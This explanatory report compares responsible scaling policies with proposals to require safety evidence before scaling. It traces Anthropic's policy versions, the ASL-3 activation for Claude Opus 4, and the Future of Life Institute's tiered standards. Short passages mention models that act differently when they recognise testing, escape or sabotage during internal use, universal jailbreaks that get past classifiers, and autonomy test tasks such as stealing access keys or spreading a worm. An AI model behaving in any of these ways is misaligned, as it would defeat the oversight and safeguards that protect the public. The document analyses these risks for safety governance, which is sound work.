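# Responsible scaling policies and proposals to require safety evidence before scaling: triggers, timing and enforcement

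## Two ways to decide when AI scaling must stop

Developers improve frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) by giving each new one more computing power, more data or better training methods. This process, called scaling, sometimes produces abilities that nobody predicted, and a few of them could be dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Since 2023 companies, legislators and campaigners have disagreed about what should make a developer stop, and two kinds of rule have emerged. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) lets a developer keep scaling until tests show a dangerous capability, then requires it to put stronger safeguards in place or pause. A safety-before-scaling rule bars a developer from training or using a more capable model until it has shown that doing so is adequately safe.

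If tests plainly show a danger and the safeguards are not ready, both rules stop the work. If the evidence is missing or unclear, an RSP lets the work continue, while a safety-before-scaling rule stops it.

The RSP came from METR, a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that month. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies with similar documents, which many of the companies call frontier safety frameworks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, also a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. That October, its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards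 Policy* gave an early statement of the rival design, in which developers would have to meet legally binding requirements before training and again before deployment.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where a rule could stop them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages. After collecting and cleaning data, the developer pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. The developer then refines it through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. For mathematics and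 computer code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. The developer next combines the model with tools, filters and other software. Its own staff may use the resulting system inside the company, sometimes well before any customer does. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through an online service it controls or as open weights, the model's numerical parameters, which anyone can download.

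A rule could stop work on a model at several points. The earliest is before pretraining, when there is no model to test and a board or regulator can review only the plan, the computing budget and the record of earlier models. During training, the developer can pause to test the unfinished model, and it can test again before reinforcement learning, internal use and release. After release, the developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but nobody can recall open weights.

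A rule that required a check only at the start of pretraining would miss much of the growth in capabilities it was meant to govern. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger pretraining runs alone. A check before internal use has a different weakness, because outsiders know very little about the systems that companies run for themselves.

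### Measuring scale and danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) applied the word "scaling" to any broad increase in a system's capabilities, whether from more training compute or better algorithms. METR also counted improvements in tools, prompting and fine-tuning.

The simplest measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. But raw compute can be a very poor guide to a model's performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a fifth of the compute xAI had used for Grok 4, released a month or so earlier, and reached similar performance. Such differences have led to interest in effective compute, which is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improved algorithms. If a developer doubles its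 raw compute and also finds methods that need half as much compute for a given result, its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that using effective compute requires somebody to choose which measure of performance to hold fixed. A model's error in predicting text is easy to measure and improves smoothly with scale, but it may track real-world effects poorly. If it does, effective compute based on it will be no better a guide to risk than raw compute, even though it appears to be.

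Developers have still used compute to decide when to test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if automated tests in risky subjects showed it was at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed model in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could order some.

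The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal version for weapons. Determined people with no relevant expertise would get basic equipment and access to the model, a control group would get only the equipment, and the experimenters would see who managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless substitute. Those tasks are slow and expensive, so testers mostly rely on questions that are strictly easier than the real task.

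If a model fails such questions, the tester can reasonably argue that it could not manage the real task. Passing is weaker evidence that it could, because answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers faced roughly this uncertainty in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices build weapons and released them with additional safeguards as a precaution.

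Even when a model clearly fails a test for a dangerous ability, it may still have that ability. It might succeed with different prompts, more fine-tuning or better tools, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A model can also pass only because it has memorised similar tasks. The Carnegie Endowment paper discusses one remedy, a buffer, which means that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present.

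A capability threshold is the stated level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Safeguards lower the risk from a model and include refusal training, misuse filters, monitoring, containment, and security against theft of the weights. At that threshold, Anthropic required protection against determined misuse and against non-state attackers.

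### When the evidence is missing

"Burden of proof" covers both who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does, and the designs differ on the second. METR expected an RSP to halt development where developers see dangerous capabilities and to let it continue where such worries "have not yet emerged", provided the tests are accurate enough. The Future of Life Institute's proposal requires the developer to demonstrate to government-appointed experts that it meets the safety requirements. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same shift, from finding failures afterwards to proving safety with evidence and structured argument (a safety case).

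In their plainest forms, the two designs give these instructions:

| State of the evidence | Responsible scaling policy | Safety-before-scaling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show the dangerous capability; safeguards are not ready | Stop | Stop |
| Tests show the capability is far off | Continue | Continue, once the reviewer accepts the evidence |
| Tests are inconclusive | Continue | Stop |
| Nobody has tested | Continue until the next test falls due | Stop |

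The lower half of the table matters because inconclusive tests are common, and the evidence that a safety-before-scaling rule requires may not exist. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". Following such a rule literally then would have meant halting frontier training, perhaps for years, for harmless and dangerous models alike. The RSP has the opposite defect. If testers miss a capability, the developer treats it as absent and proceeds.

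Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this general problem the "evidence dilemma". A safety-before-scaling rule carries the risk of acting early, while an RSP carries much of the risk of waiting.

Drug approval and product recall are a rough comparison for the two approaches. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until trial evidence satisfies a regulator, whereas a pushchair maker can usually sell its product right away and must recall it if a fault appears. The Future of Life Institute modelled its approvals on the US Food and Drug Administration, so the drug comparison is fairly close. The recall comparison is less than fair to RSPs, because a developer that follows an RSP looks for faults before release instead of waiting for injuries.

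A more serious flaw in the comparison with medicines is that a model, unlike an unsold drug, can be dangerous while the developer still holds it. A thief might steal the weights, or the model might escape during internal use. Anthropic called the risks of merely possessing a powerful model "containment risks" and treated them as a reason to control training as well as deployment. Approval of the finished product would come too late for these risks. A recall would come even later, and is impossible for open weights.

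### Where the designs shade into each other

Real policies rarely fit either approach exactly. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This put the burden of proof on the developer, much as a safety-before-scaling rule does, but only for models that had reached the stage of full assessment. If the company could not meet that burden, it had to adopt the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones, but this did not by itself require it to stop work. At one threshold, a model able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company, the policy also required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. An RSP with a requirement like that at every threshold would be hard to distinguish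 from a safety-before-scaling rule.

Rules that require safety evidence before scaling also borrow from responsible scaling policies. They need thresholds, because without them even a chess program would require a safety argument. The Future of Life Institute sorted models into four levels, took its descriptions of the lower three from Anthropic's levels, and asked for prior approval of a safety plan only from the third level up. A model reached the third level with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or with less if its capabilities qualified it.

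Either default could be set by a voluntary promise or by law, though the 2023 documents can leave a different impression. Regulators could enforce RSP-style rules, as the Carnegie Endowment paper suggests, and a company could adopt a safety-before-scaling rule without any law. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

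### Six questions for any such rule

A rule's label therefore matters less than six details: what triggers action, when the check takes place, who must prove what, who decides, what the penalty for a breach is, and what happens if rivals do not comply.

The trigger can be a test result, an amount of compute, an incident or a date. Compute can be calculated before training but is only a rough indicator of danger. Test results are a more direct indicator, but they require a model to test, so the choice of trigger affects when the check can happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework under which the developer halts only after a model has passed the "Critical" threshold. A model with critical capabilities could exist, and be dangerous, before the developer had adequate safeguards or had detected the problem. The paper calls for a plan to pause before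 such capabilities appear.

How much must be proved matters as much as who must prove it. It is much harder to show that a model with a particular ability is safe to keep than to show that a model is unlikely to have that ability.

The person who decides may be an executive of the company that wants to proceed. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave oversight to a Responsible Scaling Officer inside the company and let staff report breaches anonymously. The Future of Life Institute proposed giving the decision to national authorities and, for the most capable models, to an international agency that does not yet exist.

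A company that breaches a voluntary policy mainly risks its reputation, and only if somebody notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds few external assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standardised audits. It also cites a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, developers of all but the least capable models would be liable for harm their models contributed to.

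If one developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful company may end up in front. METR accepted in 2023 that an RSP might need a competitor clause, which lets a developer keep scaling because of what others are doing. METR said the developer should first exhaust other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and should tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A softer way to allow continued scaling is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. Marginal risk shrinks as rivals become more reckless. A binding law requiring safety evidence before scaling would remove this competitive problem among the companies it covers. But a national law leaves out developers abroad, so the Future of Life Institute wanted national regulators to harmonise their rules through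 an international body.

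## Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, 2023 to 2025

METR credits much of the design of responsible scaling policies to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation of such policies. Anthropic thanked METR in the policy for substantial advice.

METR wanted a developer to decide five things in advance: which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections its models relied on, how it would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could tell if it was keeping its commitments. One of METR's examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures for a biological weapon. If the developer could not stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff.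 If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would also have to stop building similar models until its security improved. For more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a policy might have to commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

METR saw voluntary promises as something companies could do quickly and as practice for later regulation, but did not expect them to contain the risks. It also worried about the tests, since nobody knew whether they could reliably detect early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms.

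### The safety levels in version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A catastrophe meant an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level had one set of measures for training and storing a model and another for using it, whether inside or outside the company.

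| Level | Dangerous ability | Conditions for training and storage | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly none, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, but too unreliable to be of practical help | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, usage rules, refusal training, automated detection of misuse |
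| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that makes theft expensive even for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | All the ASL-2 measures; expert testers try and fail to get catastrophic help; monitoring of staff as well as customers |
| ASL-4 | Left for later; Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Left for later | Left for later |

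Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2 and thought there was a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3.

A model could reach ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy. For misuse, Anthropic would compare the model with what people could already find through search engines and textbooks. Version 1.0 set no numerical threshold for this because the company was still working out its tests with biosecurity experts. The autonomy threshold was much more exact. Anthropic would set the model tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. Its five placeholder examples included building a fake copy of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a worm that spreads a language model to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, since the company expected that somebody could easily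 improve a 10 per cent success rate. It reached the threshold by passing half the tasks.

Refusal training could not keep a model out of ASL-3, because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic therefore based the level on the model's underlying knowledge and ability, including whatever it could do after extra work at that cost. The company considered refusals and filters only later, when it decided whether it could safely let people use the model.

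### When the tests fell due

Version 1.0 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Because a model could cross a threshold between two tests, Anthropic added a safety buffer: it aimed to design tests that a model would start to pass at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

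Suppose a training run multiplies a model's effective compute by 16, and the model becomes dangerous at 12 times the starting level. Tests are due at 4 and 16 times that level. With a sixfold buffer, the first warning signs would appear at 12 ÷ 6 = 2 times the starting level.

| Effective compute | Event | Without a buffer | With a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Warning signs begin | No test due | No test due |
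| 4× | First test | Finds no danger; training continues | Finds the warning signs; training pauses unless ASL-3 security is ready |
| 12× | Danger begins | No test due; nobody notices | The model gets here only with ASL-3 security in place |
| 16× | Second test | Finds the danger too late | Looks for signs of ASL-4 |

The sixfold buffer works because it is larger than the fourfold gap between tests. If the danger begins at level D, the warning signs begin at D/6. In the worst case, they appear just after a test, and the next test comes at four times that level, or 4 × D/6 = ⅔D. The model can then grow by a further factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous, which gives the company some room to keep training while it finishes the tests. With a threefold buffer, the same test could come as late as 4 × D/3, well past D.

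All this assumes that testers can predict what a model will be able to do with six times the compute, and they could not. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. In it, the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, but the missing buffer is more serious, because without it the timetable does not ensure that a model will be tested before it becomes dangerous.

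If a test showed warning signs, Anthropic would first check whether it already had the security required at the next level. If so, it would turn on those measures and keep training. If not, it would pause training and examine the model more closely. If it found that the test had been too conservative, it could resume training, but only after writing a new test and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

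The scheme as a whole thus committed Anthropic to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and customers would keep the models they already had. Anthropic loosened the commitment to pause in its 2026 rewrite, which Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant update yet.

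### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 changed, and who decided

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. It dropped the sixfold buffer. It also lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. "ASL" now referred only to a set of safeguards, and the policy listed its capability thresholds separately.

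The larger change was in what counted as evidence. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, while version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company had to identify the most likely ways the model could cause catastrophe, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the dangerous skill, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get the model to show it. It also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often to write into a policy.

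In the worked example, this makes safety depend heavily on the forecast. At the first test the model is at 4 times its original compute. It becomes dangerous at 12 times, and the next compute trigger comes at 16. If the company wrongly decides that the model is far enough from the threshold, it may train past the threshold before that trigger. Version 1.0 at least aimed for a stated margin, whereas Version 2.0 required a good argument and left the size of the margin to judgement, although the officer in charge could limit further training if a model was only just below a threshold.

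Anthropic also changed which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. It no longer thought that the level of skill tested by the autonomy tasks called for ASL-3, so it demoted them to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. In their place it added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. The policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of normal growth in effective compute within a single year. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35 times a year, by multiplying 4.2 (more computing power) by 2.8 (better algorithms) by 3 (improvements after training). Two years of growth at that rate is 35² = 1,225 times, which the policy rounds to about 1,000.

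The rules for stopping became more flexible too. If a model required ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any new model that became as capable as the one awaiting ASL-3 security. Training could continue before safeguards against misuse by customers were ready.

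Under both versions, the board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Version 1.0 contained the tests, so changing one required the board's approval. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough from a threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. They had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before acting on it, but they did not need either body's agreement. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

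Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a weapons threshold for which ASL-3 safeguards would not be enough. A model would cross this threshold if it could enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to perform roughly as well as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level's successor in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

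### The activation of ASL-3

The one large test of the mechanism came in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic concluded that later models would soon be near the threshold, so it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

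Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold. The activation report describes these comparisons without giving scores, so readers cannot judge how close Opus 4 came to the threshold.

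None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. But the policy required the company to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and it could not. A footnote in version 2.0 had anticipated that the company might be unable to rule out the danger even when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it continued testing, and said it might return to ASL-2 if the stronger protections proved unnecessary. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4.

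Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that an AI model would add to the risk mainly by helping someone through a long, failure-prone process over many conversations. Supplying a single fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, would matter much less. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions.

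Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' messages and the model's answers as they appear and block harmful material. Anthropic generated artificial examples of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be acceptable but were relevant to weapons, then fine-tuned the classifiers on them. Slower systems checked for harmful material the classifiers had missed, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The company aimed to counter these within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could obtain exemptions for legitimate scientific work. Testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified remedies. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

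To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One of the more unusual controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so slowing the copying makes a thief more likely to be caught before finishing. The limits were still preliminary, and the company expected that it would take time to make them strict enough to have this effect. Under another control, employees who want access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Version 2.0 had estimated that ASL-3 security would take 5 to 10 per cent of the company's staff, and by May 2025 it took 5.2 per cent.

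Anthropic (2026) later counted the activation as a success for the policy, saying the policy had pushed the company to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. This view has considerable merit, because the company spent money and inconvenienced some customers over a danger it had not confirmed, which is more than the simplest kind of responsible scaling policy would have required. However, the episode did not test the commitment to pause. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the company never had to choose between keeping that commitment and releasing the model.

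### The change to insider security

Critics doubted that the safeguards met the standard in force a few weeks earlier. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, version 2.2 narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as any employees, regardless of skill, who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it for a limited time.

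Anthropic defended the change in the policy's changelog, arguing that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights, it said, added little to the risk. At the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, Anthropic's main worry was that the model would sabotage the company from within, which generally did not involve theft.

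The critics replied that Anthropic had not said how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic still had to guard against theft by criminal hackers, but hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that cannot prevent theft by its own employees may not be able to stop hackers either.

The argument from jailbreaks also has a weakness. Even if theft is less likely than a jailbreak, its damage is harder to undo, because Anthropic can block a jailbreak within weeks but cannot recall stolen weights. According to the activation report, thieves could run the model on their own machines, without monitoring or safeguards, and get the persistent access that the weapons scenarios depend on. Anthropic had also worried in 2023 about a future model whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme. A model that can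 do a junior AI researcher's job would be a step towards that.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet it. If the company had already concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security, and had neither the full measures nor adequate interim ones, it would have been in breach of its policy until the amendment. A breach is possible, but the timing alone does not prove it. The interim measures might have been adequate, and neither the changelog nor the activation report gives the date of the company's decision about Opus 4.

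Anthropic's documents only partly address the criticism. The rule that a second person must approve access to the weights applies to insiders as well as outsiders, so the company still had some protection against its own staff despite the exclusion. Anthropic also promised in its launch announcement to keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. Neither the rule nor the promise establishes whether Anthropic had complied with the policy before 14 May.

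Obsolete made a related complaint about the abandoned promise to define ASL-4 in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published at the time of the launch. The outlet later added a further response from the company and clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, did discuss the change. Version 2.1 had also described a more dangerous level of weapons capability, which was part of what the original promise was for. Still, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and it withdrew that promise less than two months before releasing the first model that might have been ASL-3. The policy allowed this because the board could amend it at any time, so Anthropic could comply with every version while its commitments became weaker.

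### Other companies adopt the design

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy.

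Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would stay below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Anthropic counted version 2.0 of its policy towards meeting the commitments.

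OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It would not release a model that scored above medium with its safeguards on, or develop one further if it scored above high with them on. Anthropic's threshold was based on what a model could do with its safeguards removed, and a model that reached it had to meet a standard described in advance. OpenAI's rule left more room to choose the safeguards, but it depended on measuring how well they worked. In April 2025, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach by requiring safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability.

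Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't state its size. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example, testing after every sixfold increase requires a buffer of more than sixfold, because with a buffer of exactly sixfold the warning might come only as the model became dangerous.

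## The Future of Life Institute's safety standards and the 2023 dispute

Six months before Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a stricter condition, that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The required confidence would rise with a system's potential effects.

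The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, so that any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. A footnote cites a much weaker precedent, the OECD's principles, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a moderate risk and large benefits might meet the OECD's standard but fail the letter's.

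The letter left much of the pause undefined. Fortune (2023) noted that it called for a verifiable halt without explaining how anyone would verify it. The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested using training compute as a proxy and pausing only runs above some threshold. Other AI research and existing products could continue. In response to fears that other countries would catch up, the institute said that six months was too short for that. It also said that the necessary work on governance would undoubtedly take longer than six months. These answers conflict, because a pause that lasted until the work was done would give other countries more time to catch up.

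By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, but the labs did not pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed. In September 2026 he explained that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A responsible scaling policy likewise does not require a pause for a danger that has not yet appeared.

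### The tiers of the October policy

The Future of Life Institute turned the letter's condition into a regulatory scheme on 30 October 2023, two days before a UK summit on AI safety. Its Safety Standards Policy kept Anthropic's ASL labels and attached legal requirements to each level.

| Level | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk | Nothing | Nothing |
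| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy, or "very capable" status under the EU's AI Act | The national authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
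| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP, or the potential to enable AI that can do all economically valuable mental work at expert level | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

A system belongs to a level if it meets either the compute trigger or the capability trigger, but only the compute figure is certain before training. For example, a developer might plan a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, expect an ASL-2 model, register its data, model design and computing budget, and start work. If the finished model gives real help with weapons, it is an ASL-3 model, but the weights already exist and the time for approving a safety plan has passed. The authorities can still refuse deployment. The institute foresaw that better algorithms would make the compute triggers too high and wanted the international agency to lower them.

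Each level requires stronger evidence than the last. At ASL-2, government auditors look for faults in the system, with and without access to its internals, and check its security against unauthorised access. At ASL-3, the developer must estimate the probability of various harms, including those from deliberate attacks, much as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. The authority then compares the estimate with a permitted limit. The policy gives no figure for that limit, although the ASL-3 assessment depends on it.

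ASL-4 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The proof has to cover cybersecurity, human control, resistance to misuse, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and alignment with human values. The specification must be exact, and nobody has written an exact one for human values. In practice, ASL-4 would have banned deployment until researchers made a breakthrough.

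The requirements before training are much looser. A developer needs approval for a safety plan, but the policy sets no standard for the plan. The policy is therefore least specific at the stage where theft and escape first become possible. It also does not define whether a company's own use of a model counts as deployment.

For training at ASL-2 and ASL-3, the developer deals with the authority that has jurisdiction over it. For deployment, it needs consent from the authorities in every country where people can use the model, which could mean dozens for an online service. Until the international agency existed, ASL-4 systems would have needed approval from the UN Security Council. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the United States and China could each have blocked the other's most advanced models.

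The main sanction is refusing approval. Developers would also be liable for harm resulting from a leak, theft of the weights or someone else's modified version. This liability would give companies a strong reason to protect the weights, but it would deter them less in the worst cases, because the damage could exceed everything they owned. The policy lists no fines or criminal penalties. The institute wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet the standards while governments passed the necessary laws.

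### How the scorecard rated RSPs

Alongside the policy, the Future of Life Institute published a scorecard that assessed 17 AI governance proposals against 12 criteria. Anthropic's RSP met five of them. It proposed specific safety measures, did not exempt open-source, language or military models (three separate criteria), and did not call for AI to replace humanity. It failed all six criteria for binding regulation, including a requirement that developers give evidence of safety before training and deployment.

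The institute gave its own policy 11 out of 12. The policy lost a point on limits on compute, presumably because its compute figures trigger requirements and do not cap the size of a model. Only the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down advanced AI development received a full score.

The scorecard shows fairly well which proposals would bind developers by law, but it is of little use for judging which would work, since none of its criteria covered whether a government could carry the proposal out. A voluntary company policy could hardly have passed the six criteria on regulation. The institute also gave itself credit for "quantitative risk bounds", though it had only said that regulators should set some.

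### Who should have to prove what

Many of the people who argued about RSPs in essays and online comments that October had a stake in the outcome. Anthony Aguirre, a critic, was the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. Among the defenders, Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, and Paul Christiano had helped develop the idea of RSPs. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been promoting RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

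In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, compared RSPs with safety practice in other industries. He wrote that a company managing a risk has to show that the risk is below an acceptable level, and that it has failed if it does not know. Engineers can argue that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe because they understand how plants work and fail. Nobody understood language models nearly as well. Campos took this ignorance as a reason to stop, whereas an RSP let the developer continue until a test found a danger. Other critics feared that governments would copy this arrangement, so that officials would have to prove a model dangerous before they could halt it.

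Some defenders replied that an RSP already puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must test its models and show that they lack dangerous abilities. Showing this is a good safety argument for weak models, since a model that cannot help with a catastrophe is safe however it behaves. The defenders accepted that this argument would stop working as models improved.

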